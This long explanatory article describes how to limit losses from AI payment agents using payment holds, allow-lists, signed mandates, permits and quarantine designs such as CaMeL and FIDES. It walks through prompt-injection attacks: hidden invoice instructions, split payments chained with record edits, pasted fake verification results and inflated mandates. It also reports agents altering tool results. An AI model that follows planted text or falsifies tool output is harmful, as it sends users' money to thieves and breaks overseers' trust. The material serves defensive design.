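The article's remedy is a chain of evidence that connects the user's account, the agent and the task, with limits for that task and a check before every action. It also recommends that the user see and approve the structured version of the request before the agent starts. But a signature can't show whether a planted review influenced the request before the user signed it, whether the user read the terms, or whether the goods arrived.

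A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Fortune, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. Until such a standard exists, a business has to secure the evidence by contract. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises companies to check whether their agreements give them access to the agent logs they would need in a dispute. Larkfield should keep its own copies of the invoice, the tool call and the account number on file at the time. Otherwise it would depend on a software supplier that may be defending itself against the same claim.

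### Adding a delay before the money leaves

Larkfield can make any payment method reversible for a while by holding the payment before sending it. The agent creates the payment request at once, but the payment software keeps it in a queue that the agent can't change. During the hold, the manager can cancel the request without needing cooperation from a bank or the recipient.

The hold has to last longer than Larkfield takes to notice and cancel a bad request. Without a hold, the worst case under the $5,000 daily cap is $15,000. If Larkfield holds every payment for 24 hours and counts it toward the cap on the day of the request, only payments requested in the first 24 hours can go out before the manager stops the agent. Those 24 hours can span two calendar days, so the worst case is $10,000. With a 72-hour hold, no bad payment would go out. A holiday weekend could last all 72 hours, so Larkfield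 should count the hold in working days.

A hold works only if somebody checks the queue of held payments. Larkfield's 48 hours currently depend on checking the bank account, where a held payment doesn't appear. If Larkfield added a 72-hour hold but still checked only the bank account, the manager wouldn't see the first bad payment until it had gone out, and the loss could still reach $15,000.

An alert should therefore go out when the agent makes the request. It should show the payee, the amount, the account number and whether that number is new. It also has to reach the manager by a route the agent can't alter. If alerts go only to the accounts inbox and the agent can delete messages there, an attacker who controls the agent can delete the alert.

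Reconciliation catches improper payments that look normal on their own. Each day, a person or program outside the agent's control compares the queue of pending payments with orders, delivery notes and past payments. An invoice for valves that nobody ordered would fail this comparison even if its bank details were correct. A monthly reconciliation would find the invoice too late to cancel the payment during the hold.

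When the manager finds a bad request, she should switch off the agent, freeze the whole queue, revoke the payment key, and cancel scheduled transfers and any card details the agent has saved with merchants. She should also tell the bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission. For a consumer, that notice can decide who bears later losses under Regulation E. National Law Review advises banks to record the agent's name and provider when they receive such a notice, and to be able to replace credentials and reset registered devices. Larkfield should ask its bank how long this takes and test it, because the time counts toward the 48 hours.

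Delaying payments can lead to late fees. Suppose four of Larkfield's 40 monthly invoices arrive too close to their due dates for a three-day hold, and suppliers charge a late fee of 1.5%. At an average of $1,200 an invoice, Larkfield would pay $72 a month in late fees, or $864 a year. That is more than the $750 expected loss, so holding every payment would be worthwhile only if Larkfield cared mainly about avoiding the $15,000 worst case.

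A hold on new or changed bank details costs much less. Larkfield pays about three new payees a month, and if a tenth of those payments were late, the fees would come to about $65 a year. Payments to changed details would add a little more. The hold gives the manager time to confirm the details by phone. If she doesn't call, it only delays a theft by three days.

This narrower hold would have stopped the forged Dunmore invoice but wouldn't stop duplicate or inflated payments to known suppliers, so the worst case stays at $15,000. For a shopping agent, a discounted flight can also sell out during the delay. The user could instead choose a refundable fare if being able to cancel is worth the extra cost.

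### Escrow and prepaid balances

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until an agreed condition is met, usually that the goods have arrived. This suits a first order from an unfamiliar seller. It helps less with an invoice due after delivery, because Larkfield already has the goods and only has to confirm which account belongs to the supplier.

The agent shouldn't confirm delivery. If it can release the money after reading a delivery notice, a thief can plant a false notice as easily as a false invoice. A warehouse worker's count of the goods, or a carrier's record that the seller can't edit, is better evidence. The same applies to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases cryptocurrency automatically when its conditions are met.

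A prepaid balance limits how much an agent can lose, though it doesn't make payments reversible. Kiplinger recommends giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the brokerage Robinhood already offers agents separate accounts with spending limits and an emergency stop, but leaves the risk with the customer.

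How Larkfield refills the account matters more than its opening balance. If a program adds $5,000 every morning, the agent can lose $15,000 over three calendar days. If the manager checks the previous payments before adding money, and the check catches the attack, an attacker can take no more than the $5,000 already there. This limit also requires that the account have no overdraft and no automatic transfer from the main account. Larkfield's bills average about $2,300 per working day, so $5,000 would usually last two working days, and a forgotten refill would delay genuine payments.

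### Insurance for agents' mistakes

Insurance can replace lost money without reversing the payment. Hua and colleagues propose insurance that pays a fixed sum when an agent breaks a promise made by its provider, such as never to pay anyone outside an approved list. A smart contract holds the provider's deposit. The customer adds a smaller deposit when filing a claim and loses it if the claim fails.

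An independent verifier must establish that the promise was in force and that the log shows a violation. If the promise requires approval, the verifier checks whether the user approved that exact payment, with the same payee and amount, before the agent made it. The agent's own account isn't sufficient evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned.

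The proposed system therefore records each tool call outside the agent. After every record, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log so far, so a log that is altered later won't match the fingerprint. If the provider doesn't produce the full log within three days, it loses the claim. Recording takes less than a tenth of a second per tool call and costs under one cent per session, so running costs wouldn't be an obstacle.

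Detection is harder. In tests where attackers tried to make agents send money or leak data, the system caught 92% to 94% of successful attacks, but the researchers knew the attackers' goals and could write promises against them, such as one forbidding a specific phishing link. In simulated customer service, where many violations depended on what a user had said in conversation, it caught only 16% to 19% of violations with the original records. Across all the tests, it reported violations in 6.7% of runs that had none. In one such run, an agent correctly emailed the user's wife, but the system reported a violation because her address was in the request and not in the approved list.

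Even a valid claim might not cover the loss. The system pays at most once for each promise in a session, so a customer gets the same sum for seven bad payments as for one. The deposit can also run out. If a provider has set aside $20,000 and ten customers claim $5,000 each after the same attack, the deposit covers four of them and the other six have to wait until the provider adds more. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the deposit before real customers claim.

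A conventional insurer would also have to verify the amount of the loss and subtract any refund. Larkfield should ask whether its existing fraud policy covers losses when a program is deceived, as well as when an employee is, and whether the insurer would reject a claim because nobody reviewed the payment.

Neither insurance nor a refund can undo a data leak. If planted text makes Larkfield's agent pay a thief $2,000 and email him the supplier list, the bank may return the $2,000, but the thief still has the names, account numbers and invoice amounts he needs to write a more convincing forgery. Larkfield can limit further harm by warning its suppliers and replacing any exposed passwords.

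## Limiting what the payment tools and credentials can do

Holds, refunds and insurance deal with a bad payment after the agent has requested it. Larkfield can also restrict what the agent can request by giving it narrow tools and placing ordinary software between those tools and the bank.

### Separate tools for reading, editing and paying

Suppose Larkfield's accounting system gives the agent the same access as an accounts clerk. The agent can then read invoices, change suppliers' bank details and send money, although its morning task doesn't require changing bank details. Larkfield could replace this access with separate tools for reading invoices, editing payees and making payments, and give the agent only the first and last. A person would enter the three new payees each month, which would take 45 minutes at 15 minutes each, including a phone call to confirm the account.

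Each tool needs its own credential. If the reading tool's credential also allows payments, anyone who finds a flaw in that tool may be able to pay themselves.

An article from O'Reilly recommends that agents hold no permanent credential for dangerous actions. Instead, software would check each request, grant access for that one action and then withdraw the access. This suits general-purpose agents, whose tasks nobody can list in advance. The article warns that these checks don't control what a program written by the agent does once it is running, so the program also needs an isolated environment.

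Larkfield must also ensure that the intended program answers each call. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on a platform where several companies share a set of tools. A competitor registers a tool with almost the same name as a shop's genuine price-quote tool, and some of a shopping agent's requests go to the competitor. The competitor returns correct quotes, so nothing looks wrong, but it collects the transaction identifiers and uses them to call tools reserved for the company that issues payment credentials. To prevent this, the platform can tie each tool name to one server and check the caller's identity on every call.

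### Arguments, payee lists and caps

A typed argument accepts only a specified kind of value, such as a whole number of cents or an identifier from a list. Larkfield's payment tool could accept only a supplier's identifier, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software would then look up the account number in the supplier's record. The agent could no longer send the bank the thief's account number from the forged Dunmore invoice, because the tool would have no field for it.

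The tool should also have no free-text field for the payment description, because an attacker could use it to send out confidential data or to plant text in the recipient's transaction history. Software can write the description from the invoice number instead.

A value of the right type can still be wrong. Both $4,800 and $48,000 are valid amounts, so the software has to compare the request with an order that the agent can't change. An O'Reilly article similarly advises that when a request arrives by email, the model may extract the amount, but ordinary code should check it against the company's own records. In the article's example, an agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, but needs a person's approval above $10,000. When it requests $1.2 million, the software rejects the request without having to detect an attack. The article advises against using a second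 language model for this check, because planted text could mislead that model too.

A payee allow-list should contain account numbers as well as names, and someone has to keep it current. O'Reilly describes an attack in which researchers got Salesforce's agent platform to send customer data to a web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about $5. Larkfield could remove any supplier it hasn't paid in a year and confirm the supplier's account again before restoring it to the list.

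Separate budgets for each payee need an overall limit. If Larkfield gave ten suppliers a daily budget of $2,000 each, the agent could pay out $20,000 a day. Adding an eleventh supplier would raise this to $22,000 without anyone having approved a higher total. According to the documentation of Dakota, a payment software company, its customers can add a payee to an agent's mandate only if the rule also limits the total amount or the number of payments.

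This table shows the most that Larkfield's agent could pay out wrongly in the 48 hours before someone stops it.

| What the payment tools allow | Most a thief could receive | Most the agent could misspend |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment, with no caps | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Up to $2,000 a payment and $5,000 a day | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| The same caps, with a payee list that the agent can edit | $15,000 | $15,000 |
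| The same caps, with a payee list that only a person can edit | $0 | $15,000 |

The zero holds only if the thief doesn't control an approved account and hasn't stolen the payment key. An attacker could still make the agent pay genuine suppliers twice or too much. Most suppliers would return the money or credit it to the next bill, but Larkfield has no guarantee of this, so its worst-case loss stays at $15,000.

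With the locked list in place, Larkfield could raise the limit on single payments to $3,000. The agent could then pay the eight larger invoices each month, and the daily cap would keep the worst-case loss unchanged. However, the cap would slow payment when many bills arrive together. If all 32 of the $750 invoices fell due on one day, the agent would have to start early, because at six invoices a day it would need six days to pay them.

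An expiry time limits how long a leaked credential works. Larkfield's agent pays invoices only in the morning, so its key could expire after an hour. A thief who found the key in an old log couldn't use it. But if software issues a new key every morning, an attacker who controls the agent can use the new one, and the worst case stays at $15,000. A thief with a working key can bypass Larkfield's software, so the bank should enforce the $5,000 daily limit as well.

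### Permitted calls that add up to fraud

Checks on individual calls can miss a fraud that takes several calls. Suppose Larkfield had left the editing tool with the agent, and the agent read the forged invoice from Dunmore Valves.

1. **Reading.** The agent opens the invoice, which contains the false notice about a change of bank. It has permission to read every file in the folder.
2. **Editing.** It replaces Dunmore's account number with the thief's. It has permission to update supplier records.
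3. **Paying.** It pays the $4,800 bill in three parts, of $2,000, $2,000 and $800. Dunmore is an approved payee, each payment is within the $2,000 limit, and the total is below the $5,000 daily cap.

Every call passes its own check, and the thief receives $4,800. The payee list doesn't stop the payment because the agent has changed the account number under an approved name.

Taking away the editing tool prevents this fraud. If Larkfield needs the agent to update records, the payment software can instead block payments to a supplier after any change to its bank details, until a person confirms the new account. The block must outlast the agent's session, or an attacker could change the details in one session and collect the money in a later one. It must also apply when a different agent made the change.

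A separate rule could allow only one payment per invoice, and only for the full amount. This would stop the agent from splitting an invoice into smaller payments to get under the cap. It would also prevent an accidental double payment if the agent loses its connection, assumes the payment failed and sends it again.

An assessor can look for other dangerous sequences by asking which records each check relies on and whether the agent can alter them. The payee check relies on supplier records, the amount check relies on purchase orders, and the cap relies on a setting and a running total. If the agent can create purchase orders, for example, it can invent an order to match a forged invoice.

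### An outside check tested on 4,371 attacks

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how much protection a check outside the model adds. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to persuade a payment agent in a simulated bank to send money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one version of the test, the simulated bank received the model's transfer requests directly, and in the other, ordinary software first compared each request with a written policy.

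The main results come from three policies that approved one or three recipients and capped payments at between $500 and $2,500.

| Runs that contained | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| A payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| A successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| A transfer to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The two columns cover slightly different sets of runs. Among the 68,970 cases that Uchibeke ran both ways, there were 105 forbidden transfers without the check and none with it.

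A working allow-list should produce a result of zero. Software that checks every recipient against a list will send money elsewhere only if the software has a fault, the list is wrong, or someone bypasses the check. The test is therefore mainly evidence that this software worked correctly on many different inputs without blocking all payments. The software rejected 187 of the 25,640 transfer requests it examined, 148 of them because of the recipient.

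Many of the attacks came from the same contest sessions and resembled each other, so the 69,297 runs aren't independent tests. Uchibeke therefore bases the upper bound on the 790 sessions behind them. With no failures, the bound is about 3/790, or 0.38% per session. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the contest.

Without the check, all 140 forbidden transfers came from just 24 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. In 112 cases the attacker pasted in text that looked like a result from the bank's recipient-verification tool, and the model acted as if the bank had already approved the payee. This worked on seven of the 14 models. It had no effect on the outside check, which examined the transfer request and not the conversation.

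Five models made no forbidden transfers even without the check, so adding it had no benefit for them in this test. But a company using one of these models couldn't assume that it would also resist the next set of attacks.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. This is a clear commercial interest, though others can recompute the main counts from the published data. The attackers typed their messages directly to the agent instead of planting them in documents, which probably matters little for a check that examines only the transfer request. Few of the attacks combined several tools. This is a more serious gap for Larkfield, because it makes the test weak evidence about frauds like the change to Dunmore's bank details.

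The check can't establish whether a permitted payment was warranted. All 25,370 runs with a successful payment began with an attacker's message. The money went to approved recipients, but the test doesn't show that they were owed it. Uchibeke didn't test ordinary customers' requests, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the check wrongly blocks payments.

### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

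Larkfield's payee list and caps are in its own software, where an online shop or card issuer can't see them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts a buyer's limits into signed mandates that other companies can check.

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, defines two types of mandate. A checkout mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. A payment mandate proves to the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for that basket. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed order, so nobody can attach the payment mandate to a different order.

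Suppose Larkfield's manager wants a pack of printer paper for no more than $60. If she is present for the purchase, the agent assembles a $58 order and she sees it on a screen that the protocol calls a trusted surface. This screen must run ordinary software, not a language model. When she approves the order, she signs closed mandates that are valid only for it.

If the manager doesn't want to wait, she can sign open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, including approved payees, a range for the amount, a total budget and conditions for repeated use. The open mandates also name the agent's signing key. When the agent finds suitable paper, it signs closed mandates with that key and presents them with the manager's open ones.

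The shop then checks the order against the manager's limits. The company that holds her payment details makes its own check before releasing a credential for the purchase. AP2 requires these checks to run in ordinary code, even at companies that use a language model for other parts of the sale. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

A budget limits spending only if someone tracks the total. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless the previous one led to a rejection, but an agent controlled by an attacker could break that rule. If three shops each accepted the manager's $60 mandate as unused, the agent could spend $180. Aviv and colleagues list this kind of reuse among 48 threats to the protocol. The company that releases the payment credentials can prevent such reuse if all three requests pass through its system and it keeps a running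 total.

### Valid mandates for the wrong purchase

The product-ranking attack described earlier, from *Whispers of Wealth*, happens before anyone signs the mandates, so they remain valid. A shopping agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for outdoor basketball shoes. The researchers then added an instruction to one product's description, telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent obeyed in all ten trials. In six, its choice clearly conflicted with what the user wanted, for instance by ignoring a preferred brand.

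The experiment measured how the agent ranked the products, with no count of completed purchases. The user was also present and, if careful, could have rejected the basket. Ten trials with an older model and an early version of the protocol are weak evidence of how often this would happen today.

Limits that a user signs in advance can also be wrong. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated an attack on a user who wanted one camera for no more than $50. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of the protocol was available.

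1. The merchant's product terms claimed that a $50 purchase might need a limit of up to $80 at checkout.
2. The merchant's price tool returned a range of $50 to $80 and left out the payee.
3. The agent copied the range into an open mandate, which therefore allowed up to $80 and didn't restrict who could receive it.
4. A second agent should have compared the mandate with the user's request. A change to its instructions had made it accept differences that the surrounding text seemed to justify, so it raised no warning.
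5. The user saw the $80 limit, took it for a normal allowance at checkout and signed.
6. The merchant charged $80 for the camera.

All the signatures were valid, and the price was within the signed limit. The attack required several failures at once, including the user's approval of a figure she could see. The researchers recommend that ordinary software reject any maximum above the user's own limit, or a missing payee restriction, unless the user has explicitly agreed to it. For that to work, the user should enter the $50 in a separate field, because planted text could also influence a model that has to extract it from a sentence.

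### Single-use cards and agent tokens

A payment credential can have its own limits. A single-use card is a virtual card number that stops working after one purchase. The issuer usually lets the customer set a maximum amount and an expiry date, and some issuers can restrict the card to one shop. If Larkfield gave its agent a single-use card with a $60 limit to buy the printer paper, and planted text led the agent to a fake shop, the thief could charge at most $60.

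An agent token is a substitute card number that a card network such as Visa or Mastercard issues for a particular agent. The network can check that the registered agent is presenting the token and can link the token to the customer's instructions. A copied token would therefore be hard to use, whereas someone who copies a single-use card number can spend the money if they use the number before the agent does.

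The token protects less well when planted text has misled the agent, because the agent presenting it is still the one authorized to use it. If the token works for many purchases, the agent can keep spending until it reaches the token's limits. Single-use cards therefore suit occasional purchases from unfamiliar shops better, while tokens suit repeated purchases under a cumulative cap. Tokens also require support from the issuer and the agent's provider, whereas a single-use card works at most shops that accept ordinary cards. Single-use cards can cause problems when an order arrives in several parts, because the shop may charge for each part separately.

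Larkfield also has to limit how many cards the agent can create. An agent that can issue itself 100 cards worth $60 each can lose $6,000. A person keeps the dispute rights that come with the underlying card, whichever credential the agent uses.

### A 25-dollar permission that outlasts its deadline

A cryptocurrency wallet's screen may not show everything that a signature permits. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who asks an agent to get her a coffee subscription. She agrees to pay a shop called Bean & Byte at most $25 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, by Friday.

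The agent sends her wallet a permit to sign, which is a message that lets someone else move her tokens. The permit shows the shop's address, 25 USDC and Friday's date, as she agreed, but a problem arises later.

1. Before Friday, someone submits the permit to the program that manages USDC. This gives the shop's address an allowance, a standing right to move up to 25 USDC out of the buyer's wallet.
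2. Friday passes, but the allowance remains. The deadline applied only to submitting the permit.
3. A month later, a thief steals the shop's key. If the shop hasn't used the allowance, the thief can send the 25 USDC to any address.

The buyer meant to approve one payment to one shop by Friday. According to You et al., an accurate description of the permit she signed would be "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". Simulating the permit in advance wouldn't reveal the problem, because submitting it moves no money.

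The paper shows that a signed permission can respect the buyer's terms only if it fixes the recipient, caps the total and limits when the money can move. USDC also supports a transfer authorisation that does all three, so an agent's wallet can accept that form and refuse permits. The worst-case calculation should count any existing allowance among the commitments that can still be paid after the agent stops.

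You et al. tested wallet checks by generating 2,130 signed permissions, some correct and some faulty, and running 62,979 short programs to try to misuse them. In 1,680 cases, at least one program made a transfer that the buyer hadn't approved. They then compared several common checks with their own, Closure, which works out every transfer that a signature could allow.

| Check | Unsafe permissions accepted, out of 1,680 |
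|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Compare addresses with an allow-list, and check amount, token and network | 646 |
| Compare the displayed details and expiry date with the buyer's terms | 295 |
| Use both the allow-list check and the comparison of details | 265 |
| Closure | 0 |

Of the 265 unsafe permissions that passed both checks, 90 let whoever used them choose the recipient, as the coffee permit did. One of these allowed a transfer of 285.09 USDC to an attacker 30 days after the buyer's terms had expired. The other 175 started too early, narrowly exceeded a limit or authorised the same payment twice.

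Closure also accepted all 450 safe permissions. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so these figures don't show how often real agents request unsafe permissions. They also wrote Closure and the attack programs, so as a more independent test, they let an automated tool devise its own attacks on a sample of the permissions. The tool found a forbidden transfer for 49 of 56 unsafe permissions and for none that Closure had accepted.

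The researchers also added Closure to standard software for x402, a protocol for automatic stablecoin payments, and ran checkouts with test tokens on two payment routes. On both routes, Closure allowed a 25 USDC payment to the approved shop and blocked a request to pay someone else. On one route, they also tried a price of 26 USDC at the approved shop. Closure blocked the payment because the buyer had agreed to only 25 USDC, even though the payment software's own limit was 40 USDC.

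### Limiting losses on trades

A spending cap works poorly for an agent that trades. The agent may need to exchange $10,000 of one token for another, and the loss is only the difference between what it gives up and what it gets back. *Proof-Gated Signing* limits that difference. With the settings in its tests, the rule for each transaction is:

allowed loss = 3% of the value exchanged + $25

On a $10,000 exchange, the agent may therefore lose up to $325 in fees and poor prices. The software will not sign an exchange that would return only $9,600, a loss of $400, but one that would return $9,820, a loss of $180, can go ahead.

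An attacker could repeat that $180 loss many times, so the system also has a $5,000 budget for all losses in a session. After 27 such exchanges the agent has lost $4,860, and the software refuses the next one. Larkfield's $5,000 daily cap counts every payment, but this budget excludes money that reaches an approved payee. *Proof-Gated Signing* also sets separate caps for each payee.

Prices and programs on a blockchain can change between the check and the trade, so the system sets minimum results for each transaction, such as the number of tokens the wallet must receive. If any result is below its minimum, the wallet cancels the whole transaction.

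In simulated tests, the system blocked 131 of 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones. A version that only simulated transactions beforehand missed all 50 attacks that relied on a change after the simulation. The nine harmful scenarios that the full system missed were slow drains, in which the attacker ran a trading service that paid slightly too little each time. In those cases, the session budget limited the attacker's gain to $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without protection. But the budget resets each session, so a drain over three sessions could cost almost $15,000.

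The budget can also block legitimate transactions, because ordinary trading fees count toward it. It blocked nine of 200 legitimate transactions across five simulated sessions.

The test with language-model agents, described earlier, was much smaller. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku each attempted ten tasks once. In one of the six tasks with planted instructions, the output of a price-quote tool included a demand for an extra fee. The Opus agent made the exchange without paying the fee, and the Haiku agent abandoned the task. One attempt per model and task is too few to reliably estimate how often any of these attacks would succeed.

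*Proof-Gated Signing* doesn't cover permits like the one in the coffee example. The agent signs a permit as a message, and someone else can submit it later without going through the protected wallet. So an agent's wallet needs a check on every message it signs as well as every transaction it sends.

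## Keeping untrusted content from choosing actions

Larkfield's payment software checks a request after the model has written it. Quarantine works earlier. A separate process reads the untrusted text and passes on only restricted results. With a good quarantine, a planted line in an invoice can't make the agent schedule an extra transfer or edit a supplier's record, though it may still change a number the agent uses.

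### A reading session with no payment tool

The simplest quarantine splits the morning's work between two sessions. One summarizes the invoices and has no tools. The other has the payment tool and reads only the summary. The thief's line can still reach the paying session through the summary. If the summary includes the claims that Dunmore has changed banks and that accounts has confirmed the new number, the paying session may act on them as readily as if it had read them in the invoice.

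*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a stricter split. A planning model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as summary_1. The planning model can then tell the email tool to send summary_1 to a manager without reading it.

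The quarantined model's answer can still be wrong. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that an email could tell the model to write an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the correct recipient using the correct tool.

Larkfield can restrict the answer further by accepting only typed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount in cents. Software can enforce this while the model writes by allowing only output that fits the field. The thief's sentence about a change of bank would not fit in either field. An attacker can do less with a field that holds less information. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit and a choice among four options holds two, while free text has no fixed limit.

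### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads an invoice

Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It keeps the two models apart and adds a plan, which the planner finishes before either model reads anything untrusted, and a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing very little progress for two and a half years.

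Suppose Larkfield's manager asks a CaMeL-style agent to pay the Dunmore invoices that are due, and the forged copy is in the folder.

1. The planner receives the manager's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that searches the folder for Dunmore invoices, extracts the number, amount and due date from each, looks up Dunmore's account in the supplier records, and pays what is due.
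2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. According to TechSpot, the program uses a stripped-down version of the Python language.
3. The search returns the forged copy, and the interpreter records that its contents came from the shared folder.
4. The quarantined model reads the copy and fills in the three fields. Even if the planted line convinces it that Dunmore has moved banks, it has no tool to act with, and the program has no step for changing an account.
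5. Before the payment, the interpreter compares the origin of each value with Larkfield's policy. The account number came from the supplier records, so it passes. The amount came from the invoice, so the policy also requires a matching purchase order. If the program had taken the account number from the invoice, the interpreter could have blocked the payment or asked the manager.
6. The payment tool sends the money to Dunmore's real account.

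*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection in such a design. Fixing the program in advance protects the control flow, meaning which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Only the policies on each value's origin protect the data flow, meaning the values that go into those tools, so a company that fixes the program but leaves out the policies has no protection for the data flow.

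*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark and completed a comparable share of tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025) put that share at 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, but the figure is secondhand and their commentary's reference list gives the wrong paper for CaMeL, so it deserves little weight. They also estimate that a quarantined model can take more than ten seconds to process ten emails. Customers would notice that delay in a live chat, but it makes no difference to a morning payment run.

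### FIDES: labels that record who could have written a value

A CaMeL planner can't change its plan after seeing a result. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time and uses labels to determine which actions the planner may still take.

The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything that the agent derives from both is untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the value. With W(x) for the possible writers of x, a value z that the agent derives from x and y has the label:

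W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

Suppose only Larkfield's two accounts clerks can edit the supplier records, but 60 people and anyone with the upload link can write to the invoice folder. A summary that draws on both is then labeled with everyone who could have written to either, including the thief. The label is based on access rights, so a convincing letterhead on an invoice can't change it.

On the same invoice task, FIDES would work like this.

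1. The planner starts with only the manager's request in its context, which counts as trusted.
2. It searches the folder. Software puts the contents of each file into a named variable and shows the planner only the name. Fields that outsiders can't alter, such as the upload time, can stay visible.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model for the invoice number and amount. The answers go into new variables, which inherit the "untrusted" label.
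4. The planner requests a payment to supplier Dunmore, using the variable that holds the amount.
5. The policy allows a payment only if the planner chose it without having read untrusted text. That is the case here, so the payment can go ahead. A stricter policy can also demand trusted labels on particular arguments, such as the payee.

The planner may open a variable and read the file itself. Its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks every later payment in that session.

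Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows successful injections across the benchmark's four simulated settings, and the share of banking tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Successful injections | Banking tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.5% |
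| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 52.5% |

Label checks make an ordinary agent safe but nearly useless for banking, because they block every payment after the agent reads its first untrusted file. Hiding the file's contents in variables lets the agent complete some of the blocked tasks, and a better planner lets it complete more. With OpenAI's o1 as the planner, FIDES, which hides contents this way, completed 16% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with label checks.

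Better wording wouldn't have helped the attacker, because the labels depend on where text came from and not on what it says. This makes the zero more convincing than it would normally be for attacks that followed a fixed template. The zero does depend on correct labels, though. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. Larkfield has no such list, so it would have to rely on its own inventory of sources.

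### PRUDENTIA: fewer approvals for the same tasks

When the policy blocks a payment, the software can ask a person for approval instead of abandoning the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted how often the software asks. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the planner what the labels and policies are, so that it can look for a way to do the task without approval. Before it reads a variable's contents, the planner has to state why it needs them and which tools it will use afterwards.

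PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, and endorsement changes the text's label to trusted. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a restricted tool. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

The researchers ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request. With GPT-5, they got these averages.

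| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without any approval | Approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA thus avoided about 45 of the 52 approvals and still completed more tasks. The gain depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES 7.8, though FIDES also completed fewer tasks. A buyer should therefore ask for results with the model that will do the planning.

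The extra planning costs little in absolute terms. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that the banking tasks with GPT-4o cost an average of 0.4 cents each for the ordinary agent with label checks, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. If processing each of Larkfield's 40 monthly invoices cost as much as one of these tasks, PRUDENTIA would raise the monthly bill from 15 cents to $1.54.

The approval count doesn't reflect the risk of endorsing hidden text. If the manager looks at the forged Dunmore invoice and endorses it, she also endorses the thief's line, which is hidden in white type. The planner then treats that line as trusted text, and the policy no longer stops the planner from acting on it. The manager should see the extracted text before she endorses it, and where one field is enough, she should endorse only that field.

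### A false account number is still a valid field

Suppose the planner at Larkfield had instead written a program that takes the account number from the invoice. A thief uploads a forged Dunmore invoice for $750 with his own account number printed where Dunmore's should be. The file contains no instructions. The quarantined model correctly extracts the number, which has the right length and belongs to a real bank. The program runs exactly as the planner wrote it, and the thief receives $750.

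Quarantine worked as designed here. It kept the invoice from determining which tool was called, but the program let the invoice determine the payee. FIDES would allow the same payment under a policy that checks only how the planner reached its decision. Costa and colleagues used policies of that kind in their test and didn't check the arguments of tool calls, so the zero they reported isn't evidence that FIDES would reject a false account number.

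To guard against forged invoices, Larkfield needs a record that the invoice's author can't edit. If the payment tool takes the account number from the supplier records, even a thief with a convincing forgery would also have to deceive or bribe a clerk. Having the quarantined model look for signs of forgery doesn't solve the problem, because it has only the forger's document to go on. A second document may not help either, because the thief can send a covering email with the same account number.

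Ordinary software should compare the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier record. If a model reads both documents and then reports the right account, anyone who could have written to either one, including the thief, can influence its answer. A new supplier has no earlier record, so someone has to get the account number another way, such as by calling a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

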